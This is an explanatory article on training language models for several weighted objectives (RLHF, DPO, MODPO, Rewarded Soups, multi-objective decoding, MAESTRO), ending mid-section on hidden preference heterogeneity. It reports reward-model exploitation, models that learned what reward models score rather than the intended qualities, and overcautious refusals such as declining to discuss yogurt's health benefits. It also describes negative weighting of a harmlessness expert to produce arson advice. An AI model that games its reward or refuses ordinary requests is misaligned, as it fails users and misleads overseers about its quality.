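# Aligning language models to several objectives with weighted rewards, and what happens when the objectives and weights are not known

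## Preference data, reward models and the weighted sum

Multi-objective alignment methods train a language model for several named qualities at once, most often helpfulness, honesty and safety. Each quality has its own score, and weights set how much each score counts toward the total. These methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard technique for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. In basic RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to give each answer a single score for how much people tend to like it, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

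### Comparisons and the scores behind them

The starting point is a preference dataset, in which each record holds a prompt, two answers (sometimes more), and a mark for the answer preferred by a person or by an AI judge standing in for a person. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such records. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, mostly one with 52 billion parameters, and picked one of two possible replies at each turn. They could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. The resulting data record which answer someone preferred, but not why or how strongly.

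The labels are noisy too. On about 320 of these comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where coin tosses would give 50%. (Bai and colleagues suspected that this was an unluckily hard sample.)

To get from choices to numbers, most work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their rewards:

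P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If 90% of labels favour A over B, the odds are nine to one, so A's reward is higher by ln 9, about 2.2. A 75% majority corresponds to a gap of 1.1, a 99% majority to 4.6, and an even split to zero.

Only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt affect the predicted choices. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt, for example, leaves every predicted choice the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions predict the same choices if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. If rewards are learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, a reward of 3 on one prompt is therefore not comparable with a reward of 3 on another.

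A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually start from a copy of the language model and add one layer that outputs a single number. They then train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. A good reward model should rank the two answers correctly, and the gap between their scores should match how often people choose each one. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

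### The penalty for leaving the reference model

A language model can be trained to maximize a reward model's score, but after enough training the score overstates the improvement. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each, and then trained a language model against the first reward model while scoring it with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, so part of the apparent improvement came from exploiting the first model's errors.

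The usual protection is a penalty. Call the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, the policy π, and call the model as it stood before preference training the reference model π₀. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. It is zero when nothing has changed, and β sets how expensive change is. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. How much work the penalty does in practice varies. Bai and colleagues set theirs to 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary.

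This objective has an exact solution. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The final model is always a compromise between the preference labels and the reference model. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, A and B, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If people prefer A nine to one, A's reward is higher by ln 9. With β = 1, training multiplies A's probability relative to B's by nine, which gives 1.8 to 0.8, or 69% for A after scaling. With β = 0.5, the factor is 81 and A's probability rises to 95%. With β = 2, the factor is only 3 and A's probability reaches 43%, so A is still the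 less likely answer even though nine in ten people prefer it.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every text the model could write. Classic RLHF avoids this by using reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the model toward the answers that score higher. This works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

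Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), by running the exact solution backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is best for it:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Both answers in a comparison share it, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. What is left predicts people's choices from the policy and the reference model alone. DPO trains the policy directly on that prediction, minimising the average over the dataset of

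−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The two-answer example shows that nothing has been lost. At β = 1, A's probability rose to 3.46 times its old value and B's fell to 0.385 times its own. Divide one by the other and the result is 9, whose logarithm is the reward gap at the start.

During training, DPO gives a comparison more weight the more wrongly the current policy ranks its two answers. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. With the weighting, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat existing methods on summaries and single-turn dialogue, in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasises that DPO is much simpler to implement and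 trains more steadily.

DPO removes the separate reward model but still assumes that a reward exists. The trained policy implies a reward of β log (π/π₀). Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this form can express any reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, up to a per-prompt amount that doesn't affect comparisons between responses. In this form, DPO also assumes that one reward function underlies all the labels, even if different people gave them.

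### Where helpful, honest and harmless came from

The best-known list of separate objectives comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. This was a working definition from one company's research team, who chose the three words because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what the team wanted. The team also expected conflicts between the criteria, called all three at least somewhat subjective, and noted that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures.

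In April 2022, about four months after that paper, Bai and colleagues described datasets for two of its three qualities. Their base collection had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the *more* harmful reply. Honesty had no dataset of its own. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and expected methods other than human feedback to do better on honesty. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies that contained dead links. The researchers mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit.

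The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets conflicted, and a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Earlier in the project, many of the trained assistants had learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They partly fixed it by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in training, and that fraction acted as an implicit weight.

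### Reward vectors, weights and the Pareto front

Multi-objective alignment makes the trade-off explicit. Each answer has a reward vector, one score per objective: r₁ for helpfulness, r₂ for harmlessness, and so on. A weight vector w₁, …, wₙ, made of non-negative numbers that sum to one, says how much each objective counts. The weighted-sum reward is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

which the literature also calls linear scalarization. In the standard set-up, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, lay it out, a record holds a prompt, two answers and a separate label for each objective, so that one answer can win on helpfulness while the other wins on harmlessness. Developers train a reward model on each set of labels. Because the weighted sum is a single number, it can take the place of r in the penalised objective above, and every weight vector then has its own best policy.

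Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest, and five answers get these invented scores out of ten. The last three columns show the weighted sum when helpfulness has a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and harmlessness has the remaining weight.

| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines, suggests a professional | 0 | 10 | **8.0** | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| B: careful method, says when to stop | 6 | 8 | 7.6 | **7.0** | 6.4 |
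| C: full method, one brief warning | 8 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| D: full method, no warnings | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.0 | **8.4** |
| E: vague tips, vague warnings | 5 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Answer E is a bad choice for everybody, since B beats it on both objectives. The other four make up the Pareto front, where moving from one answer to another gains on one objective only by losing on the other. (Strictly, the front consists of policies, compared by their average scores. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines it as all policies that no other policy dominates.) Which of the four is best depends on the weights. A has the highest weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and 0.6, and D when it is above 0.6.

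No weight vector selects C, even though it is on the Pareto front, because weighted sums can only select from what *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the convex hull, the options that are best for at least one set of weights. A policy that tosses a coin between B and D averages 8 on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness, which is better than C, and such mixtures are enough to construct every Pareto-optimal policy once randomness is allowed. Language models do draw their answers at random, so little is lost on average. But each user reads only one answer, so somebody who wanted C will get B or D. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn more generally that a linear sum may fail to capture the intended behaviour, and note that researchers often use non-linear functions for that reason. The linear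 sum remains the usual choice in work on language models.

The meaning of the weights also depends on the scales of the scores. Grading harmlessness out of twenty instead of ten doubles every entry in that column, and the weight at which the choice switches from B to D rises from 0.6 to 0.75. A user who had settled on 0.7 would then receive a different answer even though their preferences had not changed.

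### Two assumptions, three views

All of this assumes two things. The first is that the objectives are named before training, and that each has labels or some other way of scoring answers. This is hard for a system that serves many people. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the list must then include every aspect of the problem that any of them considers relevant, whereas most work on multi-objective reinforcement learning handles two to four objectives. The second assumption is that someone can supply the weights. Methods that use weights range from a separate training run for each weight vector to the merging of ready-made expert models in *Rewarded soups* (2023), but all need the weight vector as an input.

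In *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) work within both assumptions. They start from separate feedback on each objective and train a range of models with different weights, so that groups with different priorities can choose among them. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) hold that preferences also depend on hidden context, meaning influences the data do not record. They look instead for user types, which are groups of people who share a reward function but whose membership is not recorded. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the named objectives but treat the weights as unknown and infer them from a person's choices between pairs of outputs.

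## The case for named objectives with stated weights

Every assistant trained on preferences strikes some balance between helpfulness and caution. In ordinary RLHF, nobody writes that balance down. It depends on which prompts the developers collected, how many of each kind they used, and what the labellers preferred. People who favour named objectives want to state the balance as a number that a user can read and change.

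*Rewarded soups* makes the argument most fully. A developer who fixes the trade-off between objectives before training chooses for all later users, who can neither see the choice nor undo it. The model is then aligned with the researchers who designed the study, and training toward a consensus can leave marginalised groups poorly represented. If the choice is made after training, people can look at the available trade-offs before choosing one, and groups with different priorities don't have to share a single compromise.

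Stated weights should also make a model easier to audit. Suppose a company says that its assistant uses weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. An inspector can measure the two scores separately, change the weights, measure again, and see how much of one the company gave up for the other. The inspector can't do this with a single reward model trained on a mixture of labels. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could have determined the implicit weight on helpfulness from its early assistants.

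If usable scores and stated weights are both available, the remaining difficulty is compute, because there are infinitely many weight vectors and even one training run takes a lot of it. Methods from 2023 and 2024 get around this in several ways, and work from 2025 and 2026 builds on them.

### One training run for each weight vector

The direct method is multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF. The developer trains one reward model per objective, picks a weight vector w, and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted-sum reward, written w·r for short. For a given prompt, training maximises

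Σ π(y) × [ w·r(y) − β log (π(y) / π₀(y)) ]

with the sum running over all possible answers y. To find the best policy, define a candidate:

π_w(y) = π₀(y) × exp(w·r(y) / β) / Z_w

where Z_w makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logs gives w·r(y) = β log (π_w(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z_w. Substituting that into the first expression leaves

β log Z_w − β × KL(π ‖ π_w)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_w. This is the single-reward solution with w·r in place of r.

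Changing the weights can change which answer the policy favors. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards on two objectives are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and β is 1. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the weighted sums are 1 and 0.5, and the first answer has a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5), or 62%. With weights (0.2, 0.8), the sums are 0.4 and 0.8, and its probability falls to 40%. Even a user who puts all the weight on the first objective gets the first answer only 88% of the time, because the penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

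The value of β determines how sharply the policy responds to the weights. At β = 0.1, the same two weight vectors give 99% and 2%. The policy then behaves almost like a switch that flips when the first weight passes one third. Two developers could publish the same weights and reward models and still ship quite different assistants, so an auditor would also need to know β.

MORLHF needs a new training run for every weight vector. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), Lee, Cho and Park timed eleven runs for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 102 GPU hours in total on A100s (an older data-centre chip), or about nine GPU hours each. That is practical for a model of this size with two objectives, but not for a large model with five. Conflicting objectives also make reinforcement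 learning less stable.

### MODPO: the same optimum without reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues brought down the cost of each run in 2023 with Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which applies the DPO trick to a weighted sum. It starts from the expression for w·r(y) above. Pick one objective, k, for which there is a dataset of comparisons, and solve for its reward alone:

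r_k(y) = (1 / w_k) × [ β log (π_w(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z_w − Σ w_j r_j(y) ]

where the sum covers every objective other than k. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the labels for objective k from the difference between two such rewards. As in DPO, both answers share the Z_w term and it cancels. The loss for a comparison in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻ is therefore

−log σ( (1 / w_k) × [ β log (π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − β log (π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) − m ] )

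with the margin m = Σ w_j × (r_j(y⁺) − r_j(y⁻)), again over the other objectives.

This differs from DPO in the margin m and the factor 1/w_k. The margin accounts for the other objectives. If the answer that won on helpfulness is also more harmless, m is positive and the policy has to favour it by more. If it is more harmful, m is negative and the policy can favour it less, or even favour the other answer. The factor 1/w_k converts a change in the weighted sum into the units of objective k, the only objective this dataset has labels for.

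In the two-answer example, minimizing the loss gives the same numbers as MORLHF's optimum. Suppose the comparisons concern the first objective, on which the first answer leads by 2. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the margin is 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5. The loss is smallest when the bracket, multiplied by 1/0.5, equals the true gap of 2, so the bracket must be 1. The policy's log-odds for the first answer are then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, a probability of 62%. With weights (0.2, 0.8), the margin is −0.8 and the bracket must be 0.4, so the log-odds are −0.4, a probability of 40%.

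The developer first trains reward models for every objective except k, then trains the policy on the comparisons for k. If a user gives objective k zero weight, this would cause a division by zero, so the developer replaces the labels for k with coin tosses and sets w_k to 1. Random labels imply that all answers are equally good on that objective, so it has no effect on the optimum.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts that try to draw out harmful answers, with separate judgements of which answer is more helpful and which more harmless. They first replaced the human labels with labels from two existing reward models, so that they knew the true scores. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while MORLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because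 refusing to answer is an easy way to be harmless, and one that models easily learn through reinforcement learning. At β = 0.5 MODPO's lead was larger, but its policies had also moved a bit further from the reference model. With the real human labels, and with GPT-3 and GPT-4 as judges, MODPO's advantage was marginal.

The second test was long-form question answering, with one dataset of overall human preferences and three sets of labels for specific faults: irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information. Zhou and colleagues paired each fault with the overall preference, and MODPO beat MORLHF on all three pairs. The same reward models were used for training and scoring, so this result is weaker than it looks. The researchers knew this and used a larger β to limit how far a policy could exploit the reward models.

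The clearest result is that MODPO needs less compute than MORLHF. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF on BeaverTails, and 9.4 and 34.0 on question answering. These figures exclude the training of reward models, of which MODPO needs one fewer. MODPO still needs a separate model for each weight vector, so it cuts the compute for each point on the front by a factor of about three and a half but doesn't reduce the number of points.

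### Averaging the experts' parameters

Rewarded Soups, also from 2023, reduces the number of training runs to one per objective. Starting from the same instruction-tuned model, the developer trains one expert model for helpfulness, another for harmlessness, and so on. For weights (0.7, 0.3), the developer adds 0.7 times each parameter of the first expert to 0.3 times the matching parameter of the second, and runs the result as an ordinary model. Changing the weights only requires repeating this arithmetic, without further training. A user can set the averaging coefficients equal to the weights, or try several sets of coefficients on sample prompts and keep the best.

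It is not obvious that this should work, because a neural network is highly non-linear in its parameters and an average of two good networks could easily be a bad one. *Rewarded soups* relies on two working hypotheses. The first is that an averaged model scores, on every objective, at least as well as the same average of the experts' scores. The second is that the averaged models together form the Pareto front. The paper proves that both hold approximately in a simplified setting that is plausible when the experts have stayed close together. A shared starting point helps keep them close.

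The experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model mostly support this. On two summarisation tasks, the averaged models traced nearly the same curve as the MORLHF runs, which took much more compute. The paper measures the area between each curve and an ideal point, so smaller is better. MORLHF did slightly better on news articles (0.340 against 0.367 for Rewarded Soups) and slightly worse on Reddit posts (1.186 against 1.176).

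The guarantee doesn't extend beyond the simplified setting. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), Shi, Chen and colleagues prove that under the usual KL penalty, sometimes no average of the experts' parameters is optimal. They also give a simple example of how averaging can fail. An attention layer multiplies two sets of internal values, called queries and keys, so flipping the sign of the parameters behind both leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But averaging the flipped copy equally with the original cancels those parameters to zero. Experts with a common starting point are unlikely to be this badly mismatched, but the method doesn't rule out milder versions of the problem.

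Bone Soups, a 2025 refinement, trains each expert on a lopsided mixture of the rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and adjusts the averaging coefficients to match. It was the strongest of the older methods in the 2026 tests by Lee and colleagues, but they found it sensitive to the mixture. When the larger share was 60%, the value its inventors recommend, its range of trade-offs collapsed.

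### Multiplying the experts' probabilities

Shi and colleagues proposed combining the experts' outputs instead. Their method, multi-objective decoding, has a better theoretical footing, which follows in two lines from the optimum for a single reward. If each expert is optimal for its own objective, then

π_i(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r_i(y) / β)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". Raise each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results together. The reference probability appears in every factor, with exponents that sum to one, so it comes out as π₀(y) to the power of one. The exponentials combine into exp(w·r(y) / β). The product is

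π₀(y) × exp(w·r(y) / β)

up to a constant, and this is exactly what MORLHF would have reached by training on that weight vector. In the two-answer example the experts give the first answer 88% and 27%. The square root of 0.88 × 0.27, scaled against the same quantity for the second answer, gives 62% once more. Simply averaging the two probabilities would have given 57.5%.

The result applies to whole answers, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The method therefore multiplies the experts' probabilities for each possible next token, picks the token with the highest product, and repeats. This is a different calculation, because the right probability for a first token depends on everything that could follow it.

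Suppose an answer can begin with A or B, and both experts give each opening 50%. Only one continuation can follow A. After B, the first expert gives one ending 98% and another 2%, and the second expert reverses these probabilities. With equal weights, the answer starting with A scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and each answer starting with B scores √(0.49 × 0.01) = 0.07. These three scores sum to 0.64, so A should open 0.5 / 0.64, or 78%, of answers. A decoder that scores only the next token would score A and B equally. If both experts gave B slightly more than 50%, the decoder would choose B and then have to choose an ending to which one expert gives only 2%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding by token may degrade performance.

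They also bound the loss from imperfect experts. If each expert's log-probabilities are within L of the optimum, and the experts stay within a divergence of C from the reference model, the combined policy falls short of the best policy by at most 2 × exp(C) × L. This bound is informative when C is small, but at C = 10 the multiplier on L is already about 44,000.

Multi-objective decoding nevertheless did well in experiments. With 7-billion-parameter models, it beat Rewarded Soups on every pair of objectives drawn from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and by 12.8% overall when all three were weighted equally. MORLHF was better at balancing harmlessness with humour, and MODPO was slightly better on BeaverTails. Multi-objective decoding can also combine models of different sizes if they share a vocabulary, but it has to run every model for every token.

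One of these experiments shows that giving a model a third of the weight does not guarantee a third of its benefit. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with two larger models, one tuned for safety and the other for general answer quality. With 0.75 of the weight on coding, the mixture solved 45% of the coding problems, more than the coding model alone (42%), and was much less toxic. With equal weights, it solved 22%, fewer than any of the three models solved alone. The coding model had not gone through preference training, so the theory fits this case less well.

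The formula also works when some weights are negative, as long as all the weights sum to one. Shi and colleagues gave one expert a weight of 5 and the harmlessness expert a weight of −4, and the resulting model offered enthusiastic advice on burning down a house. Someone who controls the weights can therefore use a harmlessness expert to make a model more harmful, without training an unsafe one.

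### Writing the trade-off into a single model

Both expert methods still need a model for each objective. A third approach trains a single model that takes the desired trade-off as an input.

In Rewards-in-Context (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the developer scores every answer in a dataset with all the reward models, writes the scores into the prompt, and trains the model to reproduce the answer, without using reinforcement learning. The model learns what an answer with a helpfulness score of 1.2 and a harmlessness score of −0.3 tends to look like. Bad answers are useful too, because they show the model what low-scoring answers look like.

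Few answers in an ordinary dataset score highly on several objectives at once, so a second stage generates more of them. The developer requests high scores from the model, scores its answers, discards those that miss a threshold on every objective, and trains the model on the rest.

This model takes target scores, so a user's weights have to be converted into targets. Yang and colleagues choose the targets that maximise the weighted sum within an assumed limit on how high all the scores can go together. If the limit is a quarter circle, for instance, equal weights on two objectives give targets at 71% of each range. The more obvious rule, which converts a weight of 0.5 into the midpoint of the range, would set mediocre targets for both objectives even when better scores are available. The quality of Yang and colleagues' conversion depends on how closely the assumed limit resembles the real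 one.

Yang and colleagues reported that Rewards-in-Context uses about a tenth of MORLHF's GPU hours; Lee and colleagues later measured about a fifth. They also found a more serious weakness when they rescored every method's answers with reward models not used in training. The results for Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that the model had learned what particular reward models score highly more than the qualities those scores were meant to measure.

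Panacea, another 2024 method, adds a small adjustable correction to each layer of the network, and the user's weights set the strength of certain components of that correction. According to Lee and colleagues, training draws weight vectors evenly from the whole range, with some extra emphasis on the corners, where one objective has all the weight. The model learns to maximise its average weighted score over those draws.

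Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the weights into the prompt as text. Each training step of their method, MO-ODPO, goes as follows:

1. Draw a random weight vector and write it in front of the prompt.
2. Have the current model produce two answers.
3. Score both answers with each reward model and compute the weighted sums.
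4. Mark the answer with the higher sum as preferred, and apply the DPO loss.

As Lee and colleagues point out, the labels record which answer won but not by how much. In the two-answer example with equal weights, the first answer wins every comparison, and the labels contain nothing that would make training stop at 62%. MO-ODPO's training target therefore differs from the MORLHF optimum, even though both methods use the same weighted sum.

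Gupta and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM 2 models, with one task that traded off helpfulness against harmlessness and another that traded off summary quality against factual consistency. MO-ODPO beat Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a reinforcement-learning model with the same kind of prompt. The only baseline it didn't dominate was a version of Rewarded Soups whose experts were trained with online DPO. That version scored higher at the extremes but had worse trade-offs in between. When a separate language model judged the answers, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than those of the other methods.

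Sample answers from Gupta and colleagues show that the same weights can produce different behaviour in different systems. Two models, both prompted with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, were asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. The MO-ODPO model warned against it and listed the risks, while the reinforcement-learning model recommended a fake CV and invented skills. An auditor who knew only the weights would have expected the same behaviour from both. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in a prompt can guide the outcome but not guarantee it.

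MO-ODPO's results also depended on the mix of weight vectors used in training. On the helpfulness task, using too many vectors that put nearly all the weight on one objective produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On the summarisation task, the model gave much the same kind of summary whatever the weights when too many of the training vectors weighted the objectives almost equally. Gupta and colleagues found a good setting for each task by trial and error.

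### MAESTRO and the choice of training weights

Lee and colleagues took up that problem in October 2026. Their method, MAESTRO, also puts the weights in the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), along with a short description of each objective, and trains with PPO on the weighted sum. Its new feature is that it shifts the training weights toward the objectives on which the model does poorly.

Their argument against a fixed distribution is simple. Suppose that 10% of the training draws fall in a difficult region, and that a change to the model would add one point to the score everywhere else and take away one point there. The average rises by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training on the average accepts the change, although the users in the difficult region were perhaps the ones who most needed help. MAESTRO sets up a contest instead:

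maximise over the policy, minimise over α: the average of w·r, with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

A Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per objective, is a standard way of drawing weight vectors. When all the parameters are 1, the draws are uniform. Raising them all together makes nearly equal weights more likely, and lowering them all makes it more likely that one objective gets most of the weight. Each round begins with eight prompts and eight random weight vectors. The algorithm shifts the parameters toward the weights on which the current model's answers scored worst, then trains the model on 64 prompts with weights drawn from the shifted distribution. When shifting the parameters, it replaces each reward with something close to a rank within the batch, so that an objective with numerically large scores can't dominate. The model still trains on the raw weighted sum, so differences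 in scale between the rewards do affect training.

MAESTRO's objective defines a weak spot by its low score, but a low score isn't always a sign of poor training. If the best available answers score (4, 0) and (0, 4), a flawless model scores 4 when all the weight is on one objective but only 2 when the weights are equal. The objective would count equal weights as a weak spot, even though no model could score higher at those weights with the answers available.

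In the tests, every method used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The objectives were helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on two assistant datasets, and quality and faithfulness on Reddit summaries. The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Hypervolume is the area that a method's trade-offs cover above a common worst point, so larger is better. The last column gives each method's weighted score at the weights where it performed worst. Lee and colleagues plot MORLHF's trade-offs, which MAESTRO matched or exceeded, but don't report either measure for MORLHF.

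| Method | What it trains | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 models | 101.94 | not given | not given |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 experts | 18.53 | 8.8 | 0.293 |
| Bone Soups | 2 experts on mixed rewards | at least 18.78 | 9.5 | 0.407 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 model | 20.12 | 6.6 | 0.024 |
| Panacea | 1 model | 20.37 | 7.7 | 0.315 |
| MAESTRO | 1 model | 8.95 | 10.6 | 0.760 |

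MAESTRO's lead on this task is far larger than the variation between the five repeat runs, and its lead was larger still for humour against helpfulness (8.9 against 7.0 for Bone Soups). On summaries the lead nearly disappears. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478, with a standard deviation of 0.111, against 1.470, and it came fourth out of five on the lowest weighted score. The two reward models for summaries are almost unrelated, so there was little trade-off to trace. MAESTRO takes less time overall than MORLHF because it needs only one run, which takes about as long as each of the runs MORLHF needs.

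MO-ODPO is missing from the table because Lee and colleagues couldn't get it to work on their model. Its trade-offs stayed close together even after four epochs of training. The researchers attribute this to their own set-up, which used a smaller model and updated only a small set of added parameters.

Two further results bear on whether such a model follows the weights. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could trade humour against helpfulness when only the wording of the prompt changed, so it had apparently learned something general about acting on percentages. It covered four to five times the range of a model without this training. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with new reward models.

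The rescoring revealed a problem that affected every method. With most of the weight on harmlessness, models trained on Anthropic's data refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model for harmlessness had given high scores to refusals of any kind, while the new one scored them lower. A user who asked for 90% harmlessness was therefore putting 90% of the weight on the original model's scores. The user could see and adjust that weight, which is the advantage claimed for named objectives, but the name "harmlessness" misdescribed what was being rewarded.

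### What a weighted sum can reach

Better training can't remove the limit that ruled out answer C in the wasp-nest example. If a compromise that scores (1.5, 1.5) is added to the answers that score (4, 0) and (0, 4), no weights select it, because one of the extremes always has a weighted sum of at least 2. A user who moves the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 will see the answer switch suddenly from one extreme to the other.

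This is also why evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced results. Here every weight below one half selects the same answer. If the compromise had scored (2.5, 2.5), it would have won for all weights between 0.375 and 0.625.

The penalty for leaving the reference model weakens the preference for the extreme answers but does not reverse it. Suppose the objectives have equal weights and the reference model gives all three answers the same probability. With a penalty coefficient of β = 1, the optimal policy gives each extreme answer a probability of 38% and the compromise 23%. With β = 0.25, the compromise drops to 6%.

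As in the earlier example, a coin toss between the extremes does better on average, at (2, 2), but each user still gets an extreme answer. Lee and colleagues add that it is an idealisation to assume any single model can mix freely this way.

One remedy is to change how the scores combine. A p-norm replaces the weighted sum with

(w₁r₁^p + w₂r₂^p)^(1/p)

which is the ordinary weighted sum when p = 1 and punishes lopsided answers when p is smaller. With equal weights and p = 0.5, each extreme scores (0.5 × 2)² = 1 and the compromise scores 1.5, so the compromise wins. The developer has to apply the formula to each answer separately. Applied to a policy's average scores, it would again prefer the coin toss, because the average of (2, 2) is perfectly balanced.

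The p-norm also needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons don't supply. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the choices that a reward model predicts nor the ranking by weighted sum, but it does change the ranking by p-norm. The extremes now score (14, 10) and (10, 14) and the compromise scores (11.5, 11.5), so the p-norm with p = 0.5 is 11.9 for the extremes and 11.5 for the compromise. Anyone using the p-norm therefore has to decide what a score of zero means on each objective, as well as choosing the weights and p.

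## The case that preferences come from unrecorded sources

The methods above all start from a list of objectives that someone drew up in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues, who presented their paper at the AISTATS machine-learning conference in May 2026, criticize MODPO and similar methods for relying on such a list. They argue that asking people to rate answers separately for safety, accuracy and so on costs more than asking which answer they prefer. They also object that the developer must fix the objectives before collecting any ratings, although culture, politics and geography affect people's preferences in ways that are hard to foresee.

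The need to fix the objectives in advance is a more serious difficulty than the cost. More funding can solve the cost problem, but people can't rate a quality that nobody has thought of.

### Preferences that no weights can fit

Suppose a user asks how to tell a manager that her plan won't work. Answer A recommends saying so in the next meeting, and answer B recommends raising it privately through a senior colleague. Raters give both answers the same scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The two weighted sums are then equal for any choice of weights, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that users will pick A 50% of the time.

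Now suppose that half the users come from workplaces where open disagreement is normal and pick A 90% of the time, while the other half pick B 90% of the time. Predicting either group's choices would require a reward gap of 2.2 in favour of the response that group prefers, but every weight vector gives a gap of zero.

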